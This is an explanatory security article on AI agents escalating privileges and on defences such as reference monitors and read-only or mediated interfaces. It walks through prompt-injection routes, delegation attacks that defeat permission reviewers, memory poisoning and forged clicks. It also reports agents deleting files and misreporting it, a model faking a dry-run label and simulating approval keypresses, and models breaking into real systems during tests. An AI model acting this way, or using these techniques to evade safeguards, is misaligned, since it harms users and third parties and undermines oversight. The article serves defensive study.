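# Privilege escalation by AI agents and the use of mediated, read-only interfaces to prevent it

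## What privilege escalation means when the program is an AI agent

Privilege escalation, an old term in computer security, means gaining or using authority beyond what somebody intended a user or program to have. An AI agent here is a language model that chooses and issues tool calls in a loop to carry out a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes agents as models that act for people "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Many of those tools can alter the system state, which is everything outside the model that persists and can change, including files, records, settings, permissions and stored memory. An agent with such tools may change things that nobody meant it to change. One remedy is to let the agent view the state through an interface that cannot change it, and to send the few changes it does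 need to make through a separate checker.

The running example is an agent that a company gives its support staff. An employee types a task, and the agent reads tickets and customer records to carry it out. It may change a ticket's status, but it must not issue refunds or alter its own settings (its standing instructions, list of tools and permissions). Customers write the tickets, so much of what the agent reads comes from people the company has no reason to trust.

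### From the model's text to a changed record

A language model produces text, and the harness is the ordinary program around it that runs its tool calls and feeds back the results. A United Nations University report on harnesses also includes the configuration and the components that keep state and resume work. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* warns against confusing the model, harness and product, since the same model can behave quite differently in two harnesses. The distinction matters for privileges because what an agent can change depends on the tools and credentials in its harness, whatever the model.

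Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models emit a structured request, which other code runs. Suppose the employee asks the support agent to mark ticket 4182 as resolved.

1. The harness sends the model the employee's message and a description of each tool. The model receives the tool's name and the shape of its arguments, never the code behind it.
2. The model's reply contains a tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its fields: an identifier, the name of the tool (here, say, `set_ticket_status`) and an input (ticket 4182, status "resolved"). So far the ticket is exactly as it was.
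3. The harness extracts the fields and runs the matching function. The function logs in to the ticket database with a credential that the company put in the harness's configuration, and requests the update.
4. The database looks up whether that account may update tickets. It may, and the record changes.
5. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with the result attached, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools.

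The database made the change at step 4 because the account had permission to make it. It received the account name and the update, but had no access to the employee's request or to whatever text led the model to that ticket. Any check on the agent's reasons therefore has to happen between steps 2 and 4.

The company cannot always intervene in that gap. Some tools, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the call has usually finished by the time the customer's program learns of it. Other tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and their code may run on a server operated by someone else. A short tool list is also poor evidence that an agent's authority is narrow, because a shell tool is a single entry on the list but can run any command the machine accepts.

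### Two definitions that disagree

In the classic usage, privilege escalation means getting past established rules about who may do what. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual directions. Vertical escalation raises a low-privilege user to a higher level, on Linux typically to root, the account with full permissions. An example would be the support agent getting hold of an administrator's login and issuing a refund with it. Horizontal escalation gives a user access to another user's resources, as would happen if the French office's agent got into tickets reserved for the German office's agent.

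For agents, Ji and colleagues measure against the request instead. Their formal model treats an agent as a function. Its inputs are the agent's context and a batch of incoming events, such as a user's query or the result of a tool. Its outputs are a text reply and a set of actions, where an action is either a tool call with all its arguments or a message to another agent. A round begins with a query $q$ and ends when no agent issues any further action. Let $T_q$ be the minimal set of actions that fulfils $q$. An agent has escalated if, at any point in the round, it issues an action $\tau$ such that

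$$\tau \notin T_q.$$

An action includes its arguments, so if an employee asks an agent to resolve ticket 4182 and it resolves 4128, that is an escalation, even though it used the right tool. An unnecessary read is also an escalation.

Now suppose the employee asks only for a summary of ticket 4182. The agent reads the ticket, writes the summary, and then marks the ticket resolved because the customer sounds satisfied. The classic definition would not count this as privilege escalation, since the agent's account is allowed to change ticket statuses and the agent bypassed no access control. Ji and colleagues' definition would, because writing a summary only requires reading the ticket. Even a line-by-line audit of the permission table would not reveal this kind of escalation.

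Their definition is broader in most cases. But if the employee asks for a refund and the agent gets one using a borrowed login, the refund is what the request needs. Read literally, the formula doesn't count this as escalation, although the classic definition does. Building the employee's entitlements into $T_q$ could fix this, but the formula has no term for them. A defender probably wants both tests, so that an action has to be both permitted and needed.

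Of the two, "needed" is much harder to check. Ji and colleagues concede that $T_q$ is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". Christodorescu and colleagues explain why by comparing agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions at installation and an analyst can compare the list with the code. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, only a task in ordinary language. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment "we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege, the rule that a program holds only the authority its task needs, would require a policy that nobody could have written before the user gave that instruction: access to that one issue, write access to its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session.

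Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent should now lose its write access, but its context already contains text from the web page, some of which may be hostile. Clearing the context before deriving a new policy is safe but discards useful work, while keeping the context could let the untrusted text influence the new policy.

Sometimes even the final wording of a task doesn't determine which permissions the agent needs. "Resolve ticket 4182 if the customer has confirmed the fix" requires permission to change the ticket's status only if the customer has written a confirmation in the ticket. The customer could also use the ticket for prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

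$T_q$ therefore works well for judging a transcript afterwards but poorly as a rule for a program to apply beforehand. SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, uses labels on tools and rules about information flow instead of computing $T_q$. Their threat model also covers only five attack routes, because they assume that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them. That assumption keeps the work manageable, but the definition does not require an attacker, and there was none when the agent resolved a ticket after summarising it.

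### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

If nobody can say in advance what a task needs, it is easiest to grant an agent every permission that any of its tasks might need. The support agent's account can then change the status of every ticket, even when the agent is only asked for summaries.

The way most systems check permissions makes this worse. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper describes a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens for anyone it has been set to admit. Under Unix file permissions, a program asks to open a file without presenting a particular credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the user account the program runs under. The harness in the example works the same way when it attaches one stored credential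 to every call, whatever prompted the call.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the standard example of what can go wrong, which took place at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler there was stored in a directory called SYSX. It gathered statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in that directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

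Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the compiler received the licence. There is no obvious patch. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning access to the whole directory would block people with legitimate business there. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's permissions, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not send output there.

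A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The support agent closely fits this definition because the words in a ticket can determine which record it touches, while the harness's account supplies the permission. The agent is more exposed than the compiler in one respect, because Tymshare's user could supply only a file name, in a slot meant for one, while text in a ticket can affect whether the agent calls a tool, which tool it calls, and what arguments it passes.

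### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a related problem for the US Air Force, which was how to share one computer among people with different clearances when a legitimate user might be malicious. Its answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to any data, program or device against a list of what that program may do. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

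Anderson set three design requirements for the checker and, when discussing how to prove a design secure, added that nobody should be able to circumvent it. These are the four properties in general use today.

| Property | What it demands | A breach in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every request triggers the check, with no exempt callers | The harness skips the check for calls marked "internal" |
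| Non-bypassable | No other path leads to the protected thing | The agent also has a shell, and can read a file that holds the database password |
| Tamper-proof | Nothing under the checker's control can alter it or its rules | The rules sit in a settings file that the agent can edit |
| Evaluable | The checker is small enough for people to analyse and test completely | The rules live in a large harness that nobody has read through |

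The first two rows together come close to complete mediation, the requirement that every access to a protected thing passes through the checker. The two rows are easy to confuse. Anderson criticised a Honeywell machine of the day whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The checker was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checker would answer that objection but fail another requirement, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

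The idea is still in official use. CSF Tools' *AC-25* gives the wording from the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, which repeats Anderson's three requirements almost unchanged. However, none of the catalogue's baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems includes this control.

The component that makes the final decision on whether to allow a change should be ordinary code. A language model could read the ticket and judge whether the change makes sense, and it may be useful as an extra alarm, but Christodorescu and colleagues give several reasons against letting it make the decision. A model that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests still allows one per cent, and an attacker can look for those. Nobody can prove that the model will always apply the policy. Attackers can also search systematically for inputs that look harmless but still get a forbidden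 action through.

That code needs something meaningful to check. It is easy to write a rule about a request to set ticket 4182 to "resolved". But if the agent uses the ticket system through a browser, the code receives keystrokes and clicks at positions on a screen, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it pointless to write policies at that level.

### Reading without writing, and writing through a checker

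The defence has one part for reading and another for writing. For reading, the agent gets a non-mutating interface, whose operations can report system state but cannot change it. Because no single operation changes the state, no sequence of them can either, even if the model follows an injected instruction or misjudges what the employee wanted. But even a flawless read-only interface doesn't prevent needless reads, which Ji and colleagues would count as escalation. The agent can still open a customer record it didn't need and repeat the contents to the wrong person.

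The agent writes through a mediated interface, in which a separate trusted component checks each request before it takes effect. In the support example, the checker holds the only credential that can alter tickets, and the agent's side of the harness has a read-only one. The checker accepts only requests to change a ticket's status, and it verifies that the ticket exists and that the new status is on a short list. It needs no rule against refunds because it has no refund operation. The agent's settings are stored where neither the agent nor the checker can write to them. A sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach, keeps the agent from finding another way to the database. The checker can stage riskier changes, holding them apart from the real state until someone accepts them. A person or another program then commits them, which makes them real.

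The agent that resolved ticket 4182 after being asked for a summary would still get its change past this checker, because the ticket exists and "resolved" is on the list. To block the change, the checker would also need information from the employee's side showing that the task was only a summary. It couldn't rely on the agent's own account of the task, because whatever influences the agent can also influence that account.

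## How attackers and other agents turn an agent's access against its owner

An attacker can misuse the support agent without a password because the harness already has one. The attacker only has to get text into the input of the model that chooses the tool calls, and that input includes text from staff, customers, help articles and other programs. Ji and colleagues derived the possible attack routes from their formal model.

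### Five routes

An agent can receive three kinds of event and issue two kinds of action. An adversary might control any of them, which gives five routes of attack.

1. User queries. A user $u$ sends the agent a query $q$, written $e_q = (u, q, a)$. A malicious user can simply ask for something the company never meant the agent to do.
2. Tool results. A tool $t$ returns a result, written $e_{tr} = (t, a, res)$. Anyone who can write to what the tool reads, such as a web page or a ticket, can put instructions there.
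3. Retrieved documents. A database $d$ returns passages, written $e_{RAG} = (d, a, ret)$. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the harness searches for passages related to the task and adds them to the model's input. The attacker plants a document and waits for a search to match it.
4. Messages between agents. One agent writes to another, $\tau_{aa} = (a_1, a_2, msg)$. The recipient may have tools that the sender lacks, so it can become a confused deputy.
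5. Tool calls by an untrusted agent, $\tau_{at} = (a, t, args)$. A third party wrote this agent's standing instructions, which may direct it to make calls that the person who installed it never wanted.

Ji and colleagues treat an agent's memory as another database to search, so a false memory counts as a poisoned document. Their list of attack routes is complete only within their model. For example, tool descriptions are in the agent's context before any event arrives, and the model has no separate route for an attacker who edits them.

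Ji and colleagues found that injection attacks succeeded much more often when the malicious instructions arrived in retrieved documents than in tool results. They tested an agent with no added defences on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents with tools. Moving the instructions from tool results to retrieved documents raised the success rate from 22 to 80 per cent for attacks aimed at physical harm, from 7 to 50 per cent for financial harm, and from 19 to 58 per cent for harm to data. One possible reason is that models learn to follow instructions in tool output less readily than those in background passages supplied by a harness.

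A malicious query can work without any clever wording. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant run by Instagram's owner, Meta. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, they asked the assistant to link their own email address to somebody else's account, then reset the password. Meta told regulators that the assistant had worked as intended, but that because of a bug, separate code had not checked that the address matched the one on the account. The company's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, though Meta said that the rightful owners may have made some of those resets.

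The assistant was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. The fix is to have ordinary code compare the two addresses before any reset link goes out. Multi-factor authentication, a second check outside the assistant, also seems to have helped. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it.

### How a guest gets the owner's power over the door

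In Ji and colleagues' smart-home case, one agent serves the owner of a house and the owner's guests. It can leave and read messages, open the front door, and grant people access to it. A guest may leave messages but has no right to use the door tools. Ji and colleagues got a guest past three published defences, each of which failed for a different reason.

SecAlign trains a model to resist injected instructions. Ji and colleagues put the owner's request to read recent messages and a guest's instruction to open the door into the same input. They report that the attack remained highly feasible despite SecAlign, but give no success rate. The underlying fault is that the input mixed the words of two people with different rights. Ji and colleagues propose keeping each user's context separate, so that a guest's instructions are never carried out with the owner's authority.

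IsolateGPT has a central planning model and isolated models that each run one tool. It flags any tool call outside the plan. The isolation does not cover the planner, so this does not help if a poisoned document reaches it. In the benchmark tests, attacks through the planner succeeded 43 to 55 per cent of the time, depending on the type of harm, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for attacks through the isolated models. The latter succeeded because IsolateGPT hands the intermediate steps of longer plans to an unnamed helper and does not properly check its permissions.

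CaMeL uses a stricter design, in which a planning model receives only the user's request and fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance, while a second model handles the untrusted text. In one case, the owner asked the agent to give their daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so the agent gave the attacker access.

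Every call in that last attack was on the plan and in the right order, but an argument was wrong, as when the support agent resolves ticket 4128 instead of 4182. The owner's request left the choice of ID to a message that an outsider could alter, so fixing the plan early could not protect that choice. A checker would need to compare the ID with something the guest cannot edit, such as the owner's list of family members.

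Outside staged demonstrations, too, agents confuse their owners with other people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira describes a live laboratory where twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, files, persistent memory and a shell. Some of the agents obeyed people other than their owners, and some were vulnerable to people who faked an identity.

### When the request comes from another agent

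In Ji and colleagues' second case, a user installs an untrusted web-search agent from a third party. Its hidden instructions tell it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The agent has no tool for unlocking doors, but the framework broadcasts its messages to every agent in the system, including a trusted one that controls the locks. The lock agent then unlocks the door. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if it reads a web page that contains the instruction.

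The security firm AppOmni found that low-privilege agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial service-desk product, could recruit more privileged agents to extract data, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System*. A company that restricts its support agent may therefore still expose data if a more privileged billing agent accepts the support agent's requests. To prevent this, the billing agent's checker would have to judge each request by the rights of whoever started the chain.

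The evidence on these two routes is thinner than on tool results and retrieved documents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for multi-agent attacks and relied on case studies, so they can show that the attacks work but not how often.

### How text changes rank inside a harness

Harnesses label each piece of a model's input by its source. System text contains the developer's standing instructions, user text contains the person's requests, and tool text contains tool outputs. Companies train their models to give system and user text more authority than tool text. Some harnesses also have a permission reviewer, a second model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user authorised a proposed action. Both the training and the reviewer depend on the labels being correct.

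They often aren't, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, showed in August. Let $P(c)$ be the level at which a piece of content $c$ first entered the agent, with tool below user and user below system. Each time the harness builds a new context, it assigns the content a level again. Call the level after the $k$-th such step $P_{\text{har}}^{(k)}(c)$. The content has escalated if

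$$P_{\text{har}}^{(k)}(c) > P(c).$$

No account gains a permission when this happens. The text only gains influence over a model that already has the permissions.

Delegation is the simplest example. An agent reads a file, which enters its context as tool text, and passes a task from the file to a subagent, a helper with its own context. The harness normally presents a subagent's tasks as user messages, so the label on this task now reflects how the text was delivered rather than who wrote it.

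He and colleagues demonstrated this on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. Files in a code repository contained instructions to start a server through which outsiders could run any command on the machine. The agent read the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. When the files instead led it to delegate the job, a subagent running the same model started the server. The researchers then switched on the permission reviewer, which rated the action high-risk but allowed it on the false grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

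The full experiment used 13 attack objectives, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and installing a backdoor. The researchers first tried three older injection methods that leave the injected text at tool level, with ten attempts per method. They then tried delegation, with up to ten attempts per objective.

| Harness and version | Model | Objectives reached by older methods, no reviewer | Success per attempt by delegation, no reviewer | Success per attempt by delegation, with reviewer |
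|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.210 | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex 0.138.0 | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not available |
| Qwen Code 0.21.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi 0.36.0 | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not available |
| OpenCode 1.18.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not available |

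Delegation achieved each of the 13 objectives at least once in ten tries on every harness, with or without a reviewer. Because a single success was enough to count, the per-attempt rates are more informative. Claude Code's rate was lower almost entirely because its main agent delegated the task in only about one attempt in three. Once the text had become a user message, the attack succeeded at least 86 per cent of the time on every harness. The reviewer had stopped all the older attacks but made little difference to this one.

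The wrong label may not explain all of this, because a subagent also starts with a fresh context and receives the task as a routine-sounding chore. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) tried to separate such influences using 30 invented harmful scenarios and a second set from existing benchmarks. In both sets, rewriting a harmful request as ordinary operational work made GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models more compliant, while Claude was comparatively resistant. Telling the model that somebody had already approved the task had a less consistent effect, and a sceptical standing prompt sharply reduced compliance. So a harness that kept the right labels might still lose some of the main agent's caution when it delegates.

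Text can also reach system level if an agent saves it into the configuration of a custom subagent, which the harness later loads as standing instructions. Models' responses varied widely when those instructions openly stated the malicious purpose. With no reviewer, Claude Code carried out none of the 13 objectives and OpenCode carried out all of them. When the harmful part was in a separate script, all six harnesses carried out all 13.

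Stored goals and scheduled tasks have the same weakness, because the harness saves text and later replays it as a user message. He and colleagues tested four such features across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved every objective with each. They tested Claude Code's scheduled tasks and Codex's goals without a reviewer, because the harness doesn't show the reviewer the replayed text for those two features.

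The definition suggests copying the original label with the text and having the reviewer count only the real user's messages as approval. He and colleagues did not test this or any other repair.

### Forged clicks, false memories and writable settings

Other programs make similar mistakes about where an instruction came from. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026.

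One of the attacks targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which can run nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the extension never checks whether a person made the click, so another extension can fake one and start a task that reads the user's email, documents or calendar. The attacker needs an extension that can already run scripts on Claude's website, and by default the user still has to approve the task (The Hacker News, 2026). If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs silently. The fix is small because browsers mark genuine clicks differently from scripted ones. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May and found it still present in the version released on 7 July, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*.

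A flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Builder let a single phishing link create an untrusted agent inside the victim's workspace, according to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Top Agentic AI security resources* (Adversa AI, 2026) reports that the new agent inherited the victim's connections to other services, with approvals turned off. Adversa AI likens the flaw to cross-site request forgery, an old web attack that also relies on ambient authority. The logged-in browser is the deputy, and a site acts on its request without checking that the user meant to send it.

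Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, attacked the memory of personal assistants that run for weeks at a time. The attacker sends a single email and never sees how the agent responds. The attack counts as successful only if the agent stores a false memory, does not reveal this in its reply to the user, and behaves differently in a later session because of the memory. They trained a model to write such emails by practising on an imitation agent. On 56 test cases not used in training, the model succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running GPT-5.4, and 71.4 per cent of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

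When an agent saves an attacker's note to memory, it makes an unauthorised change to the system state, because stored memory is part of that state. Visible harm may not follow for weeks, and by then the text looks like something the agent learned for itself. If the memory store recorded the source of each entry, a later check could at least treat the note as an outsider's words.

Settings are a more direct target, because an agent that can edit its permissions file effectively has every permission the file can grant. Some vendors have stopped agents from editing their own settings without approval, but in September 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that one coding agent could still rewrite another's settings. The files therefore need protection from every agent on the machine. Even in July 2026, researchers at the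 security firm Intezer got Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to rewrite its own settings using hidden text on a web page. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

### The same routes in the support agent

The table shows how the five routes apply to the support agent before it has a read-only interface or a checker. In this example, the company also runs a billing agent that can issue refunds.

| Route | What the attacker controls | State that could change |
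|---|---|---|
| User query | What someone types into the support tool, for example with a stolen staff login | The status of any ticket the agent's account can reach |
| Tool result | The text of a ticket | The status of that ticket or others, and the agent's stored memory |
| Retrieved document | A help article, or a false entry in the agent's memory | Tickets in any later task whose search finds the text |
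| Message between agents | A ticket that leads the support agent to write to the billing agent | Refunds and payment records, which the support agent cannot change itself |
| Untrusted agent | The standing instructions of an add-on from a third party | Anything the add-on's own tools can change, including other agents' settings if they share a disk |

### What these threat models assume

Ji and colleagues assume a capable attacker who knows the system's design and tools but cannot alter the model's weights or interfere while the program runs. The attacker in He and colleagues' paper controls only files that the agent may read, and every component works as its makers intended. Zhang and colleagues assume that users neither inspect the agent's memory nor watch its tool calls. That seems realistic for most people, but a company that logs and reviews memory writes would be a harder target.

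Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier. That assumption is hard to rely on when the tools keep changing. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, which are packages of tools that link the two assistants to other companies' services. Over about six weeks, 931 of them changed. Twenty-one connectors that had been entirely read-only gained tools that could create, edit or delete content, and 283 began adding their own instructions to the model's context. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and its report does not show that any were malicious. But a company that approved a connector because it was read-only could, a few weeks later, have had one that was able to change or delete its content.

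A harness can lose track of where text came from even when no attacker is involved. *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found some of its models in training adding instructions to themselves in the summaries that carry their work forward when the context fills up. Such cases challenge the most important assumption, that agents escalate only when an adversary prompts them. Defenders rely on this assumption when they look for the point where the adversary's text enters.

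## How agents take write access on their own initiative

When an agent changes something it should have left alone, often the employee's request was honest and nobody had tampered with the ticket. Some of these cases are misunderstandings. In others, the agent meets an obstacle, such as a missing permission or a broken tool, and looks for a way around it.

### What went wrong in 290 public reports

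*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files on people's computers. It excludes duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, account for two thirds of the total.

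They classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They read 100 reports to define these labels, then had an agent label all 290. They compared the agent's labels with their own on the first 100, then reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions.

Each figure on harm covers the 207 incidents and demonstrations, except for reports that lacked the information needed for that figure. Agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of cases, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or stored secrets. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40 per cent of cases. In another 29 per cent, users recovered their data only with substantial effort.

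The agents also often failed to report what had gone wrong. In 68 per cent of the reports that record the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11 per cent it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes across all 290 reports, including the weaknesses.

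| Source of the fault | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147), fixed policies that were too loose or too strict (130) |
| User | 105 | Approving everything automatically (80), approving a prompt that did not show the effects (31) |

The counts overlap because an average of 1.7 of the three sources were at fault in each report. Prompt injection was a factor in only 21 reports, or 7 per cent. Much more often, the model pursued the wrong goal (76 reports) or understood the goal but went too far (50). One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code.

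In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its input. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation, so a better model would not have helped.

The most common guardrail failure, with 77 reports, was a check that covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell. When the harness blocked an agent from reading or writing a file with the built-in tool, the agent used a shell command instead. Filters on the text of commands failed in 52 reports. Another 41 reports described problems with sandboxes, partly because they blocked legitimate work such as running tests. The harness would then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent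 of the project.

A few of these cases are privilege escalation in the classic sense. Some harnesses let the agent write anywhere in the project, which included the file with the editor's security settings, and agents changed those settings.

The study can't show how often these failures happen, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. Claude Code has 97 reports and Codex has 61, possibly only because Claude Code had more users, or users who complain more. The percentages are probably distorted too, since people are more likely to report a wiped disk than one wrongly edited line, and can't report damage they never notice. The harness's lead over the model may also come partly from the 83 weaknesses, since people who report a flaw before it causes harm are usually describing a guardrail. The reports are better evidence of which failures exist than of how common they are.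 The case for YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, does not depend on these frequencies.

### How often one model tried to get round a block

A developer can calculate the rate of incidents in its own staff's sessions because it can record the uneventful ones too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives several such rates. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners in April 2026, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

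The company monitored internal use and found that the model tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses). It did this most often when it lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or bug stopped it from working. Without a login for Slack or GitHub, for example, it sometimes searched the available resources for one. When its sandbox was too strict for a job, it sometimes tried to start the job with looser permissions. The attempts were never subtle, and they often failed.

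A rate of 0.01 per cent is one in 10,000, so the ceiling allows up to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 100$$

attempts per million completions. A long task can take hundreds of completions. If it takes 200, the average task could contain up to $200 \times 0.0001 = 0.02$ attempts, which is enough for one task in fifty. The true rate may be well below the ceiling, and Anthropic's staff probably give their agents harder work and more access than most companies do.

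The system card also has figures from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

| Behaviour | Counted over | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | Completions in internal use | Under 0.01% | Under 100 |
| Starting a helper agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Completions in internal use | Under 0.01% | Under 100 |
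| Widening its access when blocked | Training episodes | About 0.2% | About 2,000 |
| Trying to get round network limits | Training episodes | About 0.05% | About 500 |
| Succeeding in getting round network limits | Training episodes | About 0.01% | About 100 |

An episode is one full try at a task and may contain many completions, so the figures for training and internal use are not comparable. In training, about one in five attempts to get around the network limits succeeded. Telling the model in its prompt not to widen its access did not always work.

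In one case, an earlier version of the model had instructions to take only read-only actions, but it could get some information it needed only by posting a comment on GitHub. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment and falsely labelled the command a dry run. The instruction did not stop the model from attempting the write, but the harness blocked the command before it posted anything. The model said the attempt had been an accident.

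In the second case, the harness stopped an earlier version from starting a helper agent with permission checks turned off. The earlier version then started a helper with the checks on and wrote a script that simulated the "approve" keypress whenever the helper asked for permission. An approval prompt therefore gives no protection if the agent can simulate the keypress that approves it.

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them from earlier versions of the model, which had not yet had some of the most effective training. Some of those versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, or edited files they had no permission to edit. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, they also tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic found no clear case of concealment by the final model, but says this model still takes reckless shortcuts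 when less is at stake. The ceiling of 0.01 per cent comes from monitoring the earlier versions and the final model together.

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and also the one that probably poses the greatest risk from misalignment. People give a more capable model harder jobs and wider access, and watch it less, so its rare failures can do more damage. Anthropic reviewed the first version for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later in monitored use.

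### Four break-ins during tests at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to hack a target machine to retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

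- Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing hostile code on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but one leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened over four separate runs.
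- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on, so the good ending may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In its first account, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents largely as operational failures because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. The September assessment is more critical and describes two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and a willingness to risk harm to finish it.

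The evidence for the first fault comes mainly from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its written reasoning about 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the stronger evidence. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route.

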